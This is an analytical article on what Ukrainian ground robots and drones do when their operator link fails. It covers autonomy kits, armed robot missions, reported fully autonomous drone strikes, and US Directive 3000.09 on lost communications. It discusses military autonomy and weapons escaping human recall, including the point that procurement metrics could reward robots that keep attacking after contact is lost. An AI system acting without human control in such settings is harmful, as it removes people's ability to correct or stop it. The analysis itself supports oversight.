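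In its TerMIT 2.0 announcement, quoted by LB.ua, Tencore calls the kit an "intelligent operator-assistance system" that helps the operator hold a route and lightens the crew's work. This description is more modest than "AI-controlled" and probably closer to how most crews will use the kit.

### Was the link down?

A robot that steers itself while an operator watches is supervised. Unsupervised driving, where the robot steers itself and nobody can reach it, is the case that matters when a link fails, and neither mission is a clear example of it.

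On the Lava regiment's run, the operator took over for 1.4 kilometres, so the link worked at least there. According to *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026), the crew was free to watch for mines and Russian drones for the rest of the route, which suggests that the video was working then too. Andrii Kopach (call sign Matematyk, "Mathematician"), who commands the regiment's ground robot battalion, said only that such robots depend less on a continuous link such as Starlink.

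The evidence from the Achilles brigade is slightly stronger. Veselyi said that jamming freezes the video and that the kit helped the robot cross difficult ground where the link was unstable. An unstable link comes back after it drops, and nobody has reported how long any gap lasted or how far the robot drove during it.

It would be easy to find out what a robot does when it loses its link. Its computer could record when each heartbeat signal arrived, when GPS was available and whether a person or the software was steering. A crew could also switch off the satellite terminal along a safe stretch and see where the robot ended up. A published log from a single trip would be better evidence than another video.

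To be fully independent, a supply robot must also unload its own cargo. The TerMIT can unload automatically, but Tencore says no one has asked the company to make it do so without a link. A robot that arrives without a link may therefore wait beside the position, still loaded, until the link returns or a soldier comes out to unload it.

### Shelled routes and mines

Artillery can quickly change a route between the scan and the trip. Robots that rely on fixed maps do badly where the surroundings keep changing, according to IEEE Spectrum. The supply robot in the Lava regiment's method has live cameras, which should detect a new crater in the road. Navigation is harder if shelling has removed the trees and buildings that the robot uses to recognise where it is. The regiment has not reported what happens then, or why the operator took over for 1.4 kilometres, though a changed stretch of road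 is one possible reason.

The AI Kit has no stored model of the terrain to go out of date, but it has to recognise whatever it meets. Tencore trained it first on snow tracks and open ground, then in spring on forest roads, tree belts and broken roads, so its abilities may vary with the season. It is most likely to misjudge ground that looks unlike any of its training examples, such as a field that has flooded since the last shelling.

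None of the three systems has been shown to detect mines by itself. Lanka Robotics has planned the feature, and the Lava regiment's crew watches for mines while the software drives. According to LB.ua, the AI Kit still has to learn to estimate the likelihood of a mine, and it is meant to report any finds to the operator. That works well while the robot has a link, but without one the software would have to either stop in the open or drive past an object that might explode. Cameras also can't see buried mines. A crew can reduce the danger by sending a drone along the route shortly before the robot, but this takes up another crew's time.

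### Measures that would settle it

Developers of self-driving cars often track the average distance a vehicle drives before a person has to take over. The Lava regiment's report implies one takeover in 20 kilometres, if the 1.4 kilometres were one continuous stretch. A single event gives a very loose estimate, statistically consistent with a true average anywhere from about 3.6 to 800 kilometres. A robot would finish a 15-kilometre route without help less than 2 percent of the time at the low end of that range and 98 percent of the time at the high end. Twenty or thirty runs over different ground would narrow the range a great deal.

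A count of interventions also needs to record the reason for each one, because an operator who takes over to dodge a drone has not found a fault in the steering, while one who rescues the robot from a ditch has. The most important interventions are those the operator wanted to make but couldn't because the link was down, and a simple count misses them.

For a military unit, losses per mission are the better measure, because a robot that drives well can still be lost in an ambush. According to WinFuture, Tencore's chief executive, Maksym Vasylchenko, said that a regimental commander credited the kit with helping to save over 30 percent of equipment. That would be a large effect, but the figure is second-hand and has no baseline. It isn't clear how many robots the commander counted, or whether some of those saved would have come back anyway once the link returned.

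A proper test of the kit is feasible and need not take long, because Ukrainian robots already complete about a thousand missions a day. Suppose 13 percent of ordinary trips end in a loss and the kit cuts that by 30 percent, to about 9 percent. A unit would need about 1,000 trips with the kit and 1,000 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At seven or eight trips per robot, robots with the first 20 kits would make only about 150 trips, but those with the next 210 would make about 1,600.

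However, the trips with and without the kit have to be comparable. If the best crews get the kits first, their losses may be lower for reasons unrelated to the kit, and if commanders save the kits for the worst routes, the kits will look useless. Because the kit is now standard on new robots, units could avoid both problems by drawing lots before each trip to decide whether to switch it on. They would also have to record the robots that never arrive.

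### From driver to dispatcher

Software that steers changes the operator's work even if the link never fails. The Khartiia corps, quoted by Interfax-Ukraine, said that driving by video takes many hours of concentration and that any mistake can end the mission. After the Lava regiment's mission, Kopach said that "the operator stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher". A dispatcher watches the robot's progress, changes its route or speed, and takes the controls only when necessary. Kopach said the ultimate aim is for one dispatcher to manage several robots at once.

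Ukraine is short of soldiers, and remote control has eased the shortage less than it seems to. RAND notes that remote control protects the operator but does not greatly reduce the number of people needed. Having one dispatcher handle five robots would greatly reduce that number.

How many robots one person can handle depends on how often several need help at once. On the Lava regiment's route, a robot moving at a constant speed would need a driver 7 percent of the time. If robots need help independently of each other, two or more out of three would need it at once about 1 percent of the time. With five robots the figure would be 4 percent, and with ten, 15 percent. If the operator drove the difficult stretch at half the speed, each robot would need a driver 13 percent of the time, and two or more out of five would need help at once 13 percent of the time.

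A robot waiting in the open runs the usual risk of being lost. At a loss rate of 30 percent an hour, that risk is about 0.6 percent for each minute it waits, which is small enough that a unit short of operators might well accept it.

Attention is probably a tighter limit. The Lava regiment's crew used its free time to look for mines and drones, and that work remains just as large when the software steers. A person watching five video feeds will notice less in each. A dispatcher who suddenly takes over also needs a few seconds to work out where the robot is and what surrounds it, which the driver of a single robot already knows. Two or three robots per person on familiar routes seems a realistic start. In the American trials at Fort Leonard Wood, soldiers took less than three minutes to plan two simultaneous missions with over 20 checkpoints, according to Santora, but planning two missions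 is much easier than watching them under fire.

The Lava regiment wants to try evacuation next, and RBC-Ukraine reports that its soldiers expect the greatest benefit there. When a robot is carrying a wounded person, it makes sense to let software relieve a tired driver, but the driver should not be given four other robots to watch as a result.

Robots that share a satellite network can also need help at the same time, contrary to the assumption behind the figures above. If a jammer or an outage cuts the network, a dispatcher loses contact with all five robots at once, and all five may need a driver when the links come back.

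## Armed robots that cannot be reached

If a supply robot loses its link and drives badly, its unit loses the machine and its load. An armed robot that loses its link could kill people, including its own side's soldiers. Ukraine says it leaves the decision to kill to a person. In Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026), one official said that letting ground robots decide to strike would be "a very dangerous development" because children and elderly people still live where the fighting takes place. But the operator's decision reaches the robot over a link that can fail.

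Armed missions are much rarer than supply runs. In April 2026 a source in NC13, a company of the 3rd Assault Brigade that specialises in armed robots, gave AFP a total of "over 100" attacks, according to TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots*, citing the Defence Ministry, credits armed ground robots with more than 9,000 missions in March 2026, but that is almost certainly the March total for supply and evacuation missions, since it falls between the ministry's January and April counts of those.

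### Forty-five days at a crossroads

NC13 also ran the best-known defensive mission. In 2025 it used a Droid TW 12.7, a ground robot with a heavy machine gun in a remotely controlled turret, to replace an infantry team at a contested crossroads for 45 days. The operator was about 10 kilometres away, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The 3rd Army Corps, to which the brigade belongs, says the Russians never broke through and that it lost no soldiers there.

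Defence Leaders reports that the company's commander, call sign Makar, told the manufacturer that the robot drove out to the crossroads on each of the 45 days and withdrew to cover each evening. Drones watched for Russian movement and passed targets to the operator. The defence also needed drone crews, and people to supply batteries and ammunition. The dates are unclear. Washington Technology places the mission in the summer, but the corps announced it on 23 December, and Kyiv Post cites a report of a similar robot from the same brigade at work in late October and early November.

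A Russian squad moving at two metres a second would have needed two and a half minutes to cross the last 300 metres. If a lost link had kept the gun from firing for that long, the squad would have taken the crossroads unless the drone crews had bombs or artillery ready. The same outage an hour earlier would have done no harm. It is not known how often the link dropped, so the robot's success may have been partly luck, with outages happening at harmless times.

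If the link fails while a robot is shooting, its gun could keep firing. Some autopilots follow the last stick position until a timeout expires. If a trigger worked the same way, a machine gun firing 500 rounds a minute would fire about 40 more in five seconds. The safer design makes the control unit repeat the fire command many times a second, so that the gun stops almost as soon as the messages stop.

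### Surrendering to a robot

In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian position in the Kharkiv region with drones and four ground robots that each carried about 30 kilograms of explosives. Infantry had already stormed the position twice and lost men. One robot blew up the entrance. A sheet of cardboard then appeared above the trench, saying the Russians wanted to surrender. Two soldiers came out, and drones guided them as they walked to the Ukrainian lines.

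Accounts differ on what the next robot was doing. The brigade's original post, quoted in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t*, says the robot was "already approaching the destroyed dugout" when the soldiers gave up. In April 2026 the brigade said the robot had driven up to the bunker and stopped at the entrance before the sign appeared. Deccan Herald describes the remaining robots as holding back and watching.

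If the link had failed while the two men were holding up the sign, their survival would have depended on whether the robot had already stopped. A stopped robot whose fuse needs a command would not have exploded. A robot still moving toward them would have killed them if it was set to finish the attack after losing contact, but not if it was set to stop.

Soldiers who surrender to a robot by holding a sign up to its camera also cannot know whether anyone is receiving the picture. In July, drones overhead gave the Ukrainians a second view, but if one jammer had cut off both the robot and the drones, nobody would have seen the cardboard sign. Three more Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026, according to the Lowy Institute.

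### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

In 2026 Ukraine began using armed robots more often to attack. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a fight north of Dobropillya in which operators used three drones and two machine-gun robots to kill a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. In September heavy bomber drones dropped attack robots more than 10 kilometres behind the Russian front, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots* (2026). Nobody can fetch a robot from there, and to drive back it would have to cross the Russian lines from the rear.

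The largest reported attack may have involved 28 robots. It reportedly took place near Lyman on 28 October. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) traces the story to Russian sources. A pro-Russian blogger had posted footage by 1 November, and on 5 November a Russian military channel listed 18 robots with two anti-tank launchers each, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges. The Russians say they spotted the robots and destroyed them with drones. The Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November. Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie* adds a Russian claim that the robots had no air cover.

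The footage suggests that some kind of attack took place, but the number and the outcome come from the side that says it won. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) accepts that Russian drones won but argues that it won't matter much because Ukraine builds ground robots by the tens of thousands.

If each of the 28 robots' links had a 5 percent chance of failing during the attack, and the failures were unrelated, at least one robot would lose contact in 76 percent of such attacks (1 − 0.95^28). The commander would therefore have to decide beforehand what a stranded robot with a live charge should do while the others drive past it. One satellite jammer could also cut off all 28 robots at once, which would end the attack unless their software could continue it without the link.

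### What the weapon may do without a link

An army can allow three things after the link fails:

| Setting | What a person has decided | What may have changed since |
|---|---|---|
| **Locked weapon** | Not to fire without a live order | The danger to friendly troops who rely on the robot |
| **Pre-approved attack** | To attack this target, as it looked at the time | Whether the target is still there, still fighting and still alone |
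| **Independent targeting** | The area, the period and the kinds of target | Who is in the area |

If a robot locks its weapon when the link is lost, human judgement stays intact, because the only decision in force is a refusal to fire, which does not become more dangerous to others as time passes. If the robot selects targets on its own, no person judges the particular soldier or vehicle it hits. People have only judged in advance how likely it is that anything of that kind, in that place, would be a proper target.

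A pre-approved attack lies between them, and drones already make such attacks. In a test near Kyiv that the news site WhoWhatWhy attended, an operator from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law locked a drone onto an old Lada. The drone then steered itself into a dive, and the operator aborted the attack just before impact to save the car for another test. The abort needed a live link, so the drone would have hit the car if the link had been jammed.

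How out of date the operator's approval is by the time of the strike depends mostly on the robot's speed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reports in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that drones can recognise and lock onto targets about 1 kilometre away in combat. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 36 seconds, while a ground robot moving at 10 kilometres an hour takes six minutes. Suppose that each minute there is a 2 percent chance of something happening that would make the operator call off the attack. The chance that nobody would still approve the strike is then about 1 percent for the drone, 11 percent for the ground robot, and 70 percent for a robot that waits beside a road for an hour before attacking.

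### One dugout, three minutes later

A hypothetical example shows how the settings differ. An operator watches three armed soldiers enter a dugout and approves an attack by a robot carrying explosives. The robot is 500 metres away and travels at 10 kilometres an hour, so it needs three minutes to get there. The link fails after 20 seconds, so nobody can reach the robot for the remaining 160.

A minute later the soldiers decide to surrender and hold up a piece of cardboard, as the men in the Kharkiv region did. If the weapon is locked, the robot stops or arrives with a disabled fuse, and the men live. If the robot has a pre-approved attack to finish, its software matches the view ahead to the stored image of the dugout and detonates the charge. To stop the attack, the software would have to detect the cardboard, read the handwriting and treat the message as sincere. A robot that selects its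 own targets could be worse, because soldiers who climb out and walk towards the Ukrainian lines look like advancing infantry.

Suppose instead that a mortar round hits the dugout first and leaves all three too badly wounded to fight. If the robot finishes the approved attack, it will kill men who are no longer a threat. From its camera, less than a metre off the ground, a man who cannot move looks much like a man lying in wait. A human operator could make the same mistake, but could also check with a drone, or hold the robot outside and wait.

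The last possibility is that the soldiers leave by a trench at the back and two villagers take shelter in the dugout. The result depends on what the software is following. If the approval was for the dugout, the robot kills the villagers. If it was for three particular soldiers, the robot may stop because it cannot find them, which is the better outcome, but a tracker usually loses people once they go indoors. A robot choosing its own targets would have to distinguish, in bad light, between a villager in a dark coat and a soldier.

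An expiry time on the approval would help in all these cases. If the approval lapsed after 60 seconds without contact, the robot would stop 80 seconds after setting out, having covered about 220 metres with about 280 to go. The unit might lose the robot there, but the robot would not kill anyone in the dugout on an outdated approval.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

There is no known public case of a ground robot firing after its link failed. The closest evidence comes from aircraft, starting with a *New Scientist* article of 10 June 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises that article. The article's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event at Ukraine's embassy in London.

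Kokhanovskyy said that about two years earlier a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters three to five kilometres to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. After about ten minutes they switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they looked for targets and attacked them. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, a remark also quoted in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026). Piloted drones later found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry. He called the operation a single test that was never repeated on a larger scale.

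In Kokhanovskyy's own account, the unit deliberately sent the drones out with no communications link or video, so the test is evidence about independent targeting, not about a weapon that lost its operator midway. Later retellings changed the detail about the link. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* says the drones "were cut off from their communications link", which sounds like jamming.

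It is established that a man who says he supplied the technology described the test in public. He also said that he was not there, and the Ukrainian military did not answer *New Scientist*'s questions, according to the Swiss news site Watson. The claim that the drones killed the soldiers is inferred from what the reconnaissance drones showed afterwards. This is plausible, but the area was among the most heavily shelled parts of the front, and bodies and a wrecked lorry do not show which weapon hit them or what the software identified them as. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the account as unconfirmed, which seems right.

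RBC-Ukraine, citing Ars Technica, reports that the Ukrainian government forbids using AI in the final stage of an attack. But Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said in July that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Either the ban has exceptions for tests, or the tests go beyond what it allows.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had been fully autonomous. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that article, sets out the evidence, which came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators:

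- The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator.
- About six flew together, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside, which cost a few hundred dollars each.
- The data on the computer was not encrypted. It included images of the terrain for navigation, and code that showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

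The deaths are certain, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. The missing antennas and the radio silence make it very likely that nobody was steering the drone. The claim that it chose its own aim point is a further inference, based mostly on the code. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and the article does not show the one that killed the three people. The investigators were all Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian crimes. Even so, the physical evidence is hard to explain any other way.

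People made many of the choices behind this attack. Investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick out the propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building and exploded beside it before reaching the tanks. Ukrainian officials said Russia hit more than 200 petrol stations in June and July (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Now Russia and Ukraine are fighting it out on the gas station*). The acting mayor of Zaporizhzhia counted 54 strikes on stations in 24 days, with four people killed. This explosion probably caused three of those deaths.

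Keeping a person in control protects bystanders only if that person wants to protect them. An operator with a live picture might have steered the drone around the building, but would have been much less likely to turn it away to spare civilians, since the campaign targeted places where civilians gather.

### No recall, no correction, no record

The operator in The Fourth Law's test could save the Lada because the link worked. Without a link, an army cannot call off an attack when a ceasefire begins, when its own troops take the position early, or when somebody notices that the target was a mistake. If the weapon is set to lock when the link fails, losing the ability to call off an attack does no harm. With the other settings, the crew can call off an attack only until the link fails, and it does not know in advance when that will be.

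Mistakes also become harder to correct because the same software repeats them. An operator who mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle may look again, but ten drones running the same program will tend to make the same mistake, and nobody will learn of it in time to stop an eleventh. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) adds in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that many such weapons are black boxes that respond to countless features of their surroundings, so testing cannot show everything they might react to.

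After an attack, investigators may have nothing to examine. Kokhanovskyy's drones sent no video, and an exploding weapon may destroy its own memory. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had wreckage from the drone that killed the three people and from other Molniyas, some of them largely intact, and the Russians had not encrypted the data. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its onboard software to stop Russia copying it, which would also hinder an outside investigator. A robot with a machine gun may return with its images and the times of its shots still stored, whereas one that blows itself up would have to drop a recorder first.

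### Who answers for it

If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, responsibility could fall on the commander who authorised it, the operator who switched it on, the developer, the engineers who trained the model or the body that certified it. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, lists these possibilities in the Homeland Security News Wire article and calls the result an accountability gap. Areej is mainly worried about weapons that keep learning in the field. Neither the 2024 drones nor the Zaporizhzhia drone is known to have done this.

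The gap in responsibility exists even when the robot does not learn. In the dugout example, the operator reasonably approved an attack on three armed soldiers. The commander allowed robots to finish approved attacks because jamming was bad that week. The developer's software recognised the dugout correctly. The two villagers still die, and the operator, commander and developer can each truthfully say that their own part worked.

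But responsibility is easier to assign for a lost link than for most AI failures, because what the robot does next depends on a setting that somebody chose before the trip. An army could require a named officer to enable any firing without contact, one mission at a time, and record the name with the route. The officer would then answer for what was foreseeable, such as people moving in and out of a dugout. This would not cover every software fault, but the choice would no longer be left to a factory default.

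### What jamming rewards

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to hand decisions to software. CSIS estimates that drones that steer themselves over the last stretch hit their targets 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones that need an operator throughout. A unit therefore uses one or two drones for each target instead of eight or nine. Armed ground robots cost between $10,000 and $30,000, according to Small Wars Journal. If the same ratio held for them, hitting a target with $20,000 robots would cost $20,000 to $40,000 instead of $160,000 to $180,000.

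Those figures are for drones finishing an attack on a target that a person had chosen, so they do not show that independent targeting works. The last stretch is also much harder for ground robots than for aircraft. But at each step, armies have the same incentive to give their weapons more autonomy. Once an army lets its weapons finish approved attacks, a longer outage makes the approvals too old to use, and the obvious next step is to let the software look for a new target. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute told Noone that the Ukrainians are probably working hard on full autonomy and will "probably crack the problem at scale".

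If robots lock their weapons when they lose their link, jamming them protects the troops near the jammer. If they are instead set to choose their own targets, jamming cuts off the only person who could stop them from shooting a soldier who has surrendered. An army that expected this might jam less, but it would probably jam anyway, because its crews cannot tell how a particular robot is set.

### Limits set in advance

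Defenders of these weapons reply that a person is still in control if that person has fixed the place, the time and the kind of target beforehand. The three limits are not equally dependable. A time limit needs only a clock, which jamming does not stop. A limit on place works only if the robot knows where it is, and the jamming that cuts its link often blocks its GPS as well. If the robot's estimate of its position is off by 50 metres, the boundary does not protect a farmhouse 40 metres from the trench it is meant to attack. A limit on the kind of target works better for tanks, which are fairly easy to recognise, than for men with rifles, who are easy to confuse with men carrying spades.

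People had set limits in both aircraft cases. Kokhanovskyy's drones attacked anything they found in a given area, so the boundary was the only safeguard, and it was enough only if no one else was there. In Zaporizhzhia the operator apparently chose the place and the software looked for one kind of object, but the place was a petrol station in a city. Limits set in advance can therefore stand in for a person's judgement for a short time, against vehicles, on ground known to be empty of civilians. They work badly when the targets are people, and they become less reliable as time passes.

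### Mines and homing missiles

Armies have long used weapons that act without contact with an operator. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, and some anti-tank missiles guide themselves after launch. A rule against every weapon that nobody can call back would therefore ban much of what armies already own.

But something limits the harm each of these weapons can do. A homing missile crosses two kilometres in well under half a minute, which leaves little time for a crew to surrender, while a robot takes 12 minutes. A mine lasts far longer, but it stays where someone put it, so an army that keeps maps can mark the field and clear it. Where armies did not, mines have killed civilians for decades after the fighting, which makes them an odd precedent to rely on. A robot that chooses its own targets can move, and it remains a threat for much longer than a missile. Its battery limits how long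 it can operate. Most armed robots in Ukraine survive about 24 hours before they run down or the enemy destroys them, according to Deccan Herald, but a village can change hands in that time.

### What a locked weapon costs

The hardest objection to answer is that locking a robot's gun when the link is lost can get soldiers killed. Kyiv Post describes infantry of the 3rd Brigade attacking while robots with heavy machine guns or grenade launchers fire on the Russian positions. If the guns stop firing partway through the attack, the Russians are free to shoot at soldiers in the open. More soldiers can also die later trying to take a lost position, as infantry did at the dugout in the Kharkiv region before the robots took it.

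In an infantry assault, though, the same soldiers are the best reason to lock the gun when the link is lost. They are running towards the trench it is firing at, and from 300 metres away they reach it in two and a half minutes. If the gun kept firing on its last orders, it would then be shooting at its own side, and RBC-Ukraine lists such friendly fire among the serious risks of full autonomy. At most, the crew could set the gun before the attack to keep firing for the few seconds when the soldiers are certain to be clear of the target. At the 2025 crossroads no infantry stood beside the robot, so if its gun had gone silent, the first loss would have been ground.

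There are simpler remedies for a lost link than software that keeps firing without an operator. A low-frequency backup radio can carry a fire or cease-fire order, and a drone overhead can supply video if its own link still works. Soldiers attacking beside a robot could carry a short-range controller and take over the gun. A second robot on a different network could cover the same trench. None of these helps a robot alone behind enemy lines, but no friendly soldiers there depend on its gun, so locking it means losing only the robot and the attack.

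## Rules on weapons that lose contact with their operators

Few published rules cover what a weapon may do once its operator can't reach it. The clearest was a sentence in a 2012 US Defense Department directive, but the department removed that sentence in 2023. The law of armed conflict includes older duties that are relevant, but they don't mention communications.

### A sentence on lost communications

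The first version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an unmanned vehicle, its designers had to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" it did not choose and attack new targets by itself. It could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already selected.

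The Department of Defense kept the sentence when it made administrative changes in May 2017, but the next full version of the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits it. Other parts of the 2023 text partly serve the same purpose. A weapon must complete an attack within a time and an area that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A robot without a link can't obtain that input, so it would have to stop once it could no longer keep within those limits, but until then it may carry on. As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the directive, like the 2012 version, lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. Designers must keep the probability and consequences of failures low.

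The change matters less than it seems to, because the 2012 rule let three senior officials approve exceptions. The 2023 text requires the same level of approval for a robot that starts choosing its own targets when its link drops, because such a robot has an autonomous mode.

The two rules treat accidents differently. The 2012 sentence specified what the weapon must not do, regardless of intent. The 2023 exemption from senior review depends on whether a weapon has a mode in which its makers intend it to act autonomously. If a robot loses its link and its software mistakes a new group of soldiers for the one its operator chose, the robot still officially has no such mode. Only the general duty to limit failures applies, which the department defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels".

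Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotated the new one for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Noteworthy*, Scharre (2023) pointed out that the new text clarifies that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review, but he did not mention the missing sentence. He also noted that testing must now provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons work as expected, rather than "ensure" it, which he called a softer requirement.

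President Trump ordered another revision of the directive on 5 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No new version seems to have become public by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or may not have published the text. Congress should know which, because a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to report any change to the directive to the defence committees within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

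### One robot in three categories

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target and whether anyone can stop the attack. Suppose an American unit guarded a crossroads with a machine-gun robot like the one that NC13, the Ukrainian robot company, used in 2025. (The directive doesn't bind Ukraine.) The robot's category would depend on its software and, in one case, on its link:

| How the robot is set up | While the link works | After the link fails |
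|---|---|---|
| The operator selects each target, and the software keeps the gun on it | Semi-autonomous | Still semi-autonomous if it attacks only that target |
| The software selects targets, and the operator can stop it | Operator-supervised | Autonomous in practice, because nobody can stop it |
| The software selects targets, and nobody is able to stop it | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The first row includes "fire and forget" missiles, which the directive classes as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target before launch. By the same reasoning, a robot that drives for three minutes without a link to blow up an approved dugout is semi-autonomous, and its designers need no senior review. The directive does not limit how long before the strike the operator can choose the target.

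The definition in the second row requires that operators be able to "intervene and terminate engagements" before a weapon does unacceptable damage, even when the weapon fails. Jamming is one of the listed causes of failure. Together, the two definitions seem to mean that a robot counts as supervised only if it stops firing by itself when it loses its link. This is an inference, because the directive doesn't say so explicitly.

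Supervised weapons do not need the senior review if they defend certain things against equipment, such as incoming drones or missiles, but not against people. The 2012 rules required the defended thing to have people in it, so, as Scharre points out, somebody was close enough to switch off a faulty weapon by hand. Under the 2023 version, a supervised weapon can defend a staffed site without being located there, and it can also defend unmanned vehicles. A robot that shoots down FPV drones attacking a convoy of supply robots could now qualify even if its supervisor is 100 kilometres away on a satellite link. The 2023 revision thus made more supervision depend on communications, and it also removed the sentence about losing them.

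American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, lists the supposed ban among common myths, and the Congressional Research Service also corrects it. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Since the defence law for fiscal 2026, the department must tell Congress about each waiver.

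### The 2026 argument over definitions

The definitions became a public issue in early 2026, when Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". By June the obscure directive was at the centre of a debate in Washington about military AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

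Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for keeping the existing categories and making them more precise. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against such a formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance spotted it, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear under the directive whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one, and Tan thinks that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement.

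The problem is worse for ground robots because they are slower and their target may be infantry, who scatter more easily than tanks. A tighter definition would help after a lost link by making clear when the approved target no longer exists and the robot has to stop. A maximum age for each approval would be a simpler way to determine when it has to stop.

Tan also finds the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", too vague. The vagueness was deliberate. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates. This is reasonable, because a gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea needs less supervision than one aimed at a village street. But the vagueness also makes it hard to show that a particular robot breaks the rule.

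The June memorandum orders faster adoption of military AI, but it also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a robot that has lost its link. Read literally, the memorandum would rule out unsupervised weapons or at least require them to shut down when contact ends. The Pentagon is unlikely to read it that way. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Under the new text, AI would start actions while people monitor them. The doctrine adds that fast-moving wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

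The memorandum also requires that no company be able, without the government's approval, to disable or degrade an AI system that American troops rely on. Ukraine has no such guarantee for its satellite links.

A later president could undo all of this, since the directive is Defense Department policy and not law. The Council on Foreign Relations has urged Congress to put the revised rules into law once the Pentagon issues them.

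### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

While due to revise the rules, the Pentagon also began reorganising the forces that will use the robots. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced plans for a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's drone and robot programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department wants to nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027.

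For now, the main change is in procurement. A small office already coordinates spending on autonomy and is testing a new way to buy equipment, according to the National Law Review, though the services still hold most of the money. The president can create the command and then notify Congress, but the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with more limited buying powers. The army has ordered faster delivery of autonomous combat vehicles and weapons by fiscal 2028.

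None of the published plans changes Directive 3000.09. The same senior officials would still have to approve an autonomous weapon, and the command would be subject to the directive's rules on lost links, with any gaps they have.

The new buying model could still affect what robots do when they lose contact. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter in which the project's leaders wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems to expand. If testers count only completed missions, a robot that keeps attacking after it loses contact will score higher than one that stops. To prevent this, testers would also have to jam the robots and mark down any that attacked something their operators hadn't chosen.

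### The duty to call off an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out the main duties in an attack. Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The treaty requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks on anyone who has clearly shown an intention to surrender. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. It also requires an army to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

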